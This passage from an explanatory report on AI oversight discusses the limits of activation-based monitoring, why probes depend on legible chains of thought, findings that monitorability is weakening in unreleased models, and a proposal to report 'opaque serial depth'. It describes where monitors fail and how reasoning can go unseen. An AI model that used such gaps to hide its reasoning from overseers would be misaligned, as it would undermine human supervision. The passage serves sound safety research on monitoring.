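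The argument against relying on these measurements now is that they work least well where they would matter most. CODI's intermediate values became unreadable as the problems grew longer. In the looped model that Kirin studied, activations predicted correctness no better than word counts did. Understanding AI says that research on model internals has produced valuable insights but few practical techniques for supervising behaviour. AISI's primer is cautious about monitoring in general, and describes many of the techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood.

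Less legible text also makes activation measures harder to build. Many probes are trained on labels that a judge model assigns after reading the trace, and researchers check verbalisers partly by comparing their descriptions with the text. If the model writes nothing between the question and the answer, the judge can label only the result. Researchers can avoid this problem on tasks with known intermediate values, as Liang and Pan did, but they have no such values for an agent's plan. Activation monitoring may therefore need legible reasoning for training, and it may not carry over to a model that reasons differently.

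The evidence at the end of 2026 favours using activations to raise additional alarms while keeping the text as legible as possible. Waiting for better probes is risky, because Taylor and colleagues found in tests of unreleased models that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected. Developers can train models to write more informative chains of thought, as Anwar and colleagues did, or choose a smaller model that writes more. Inc. Russia notes that such a model can sometimes match a larger model that writes a shorter chain, and is easier to monitor, but needs more computation.

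Outsiders currently have no reliable way to find out how much reasoning a company's architecture lets a model do without writing it out. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes that companies work with independent evaluators to report the "opaque serial depth" of all their near-frontier models, including internal prototypes. Opaque serial depth is roughly the length of the longest series of dependent operations that a model can perform without producing readable text in between. Evaluators could verify the reports by interviewing employees, without seeing the architecture.
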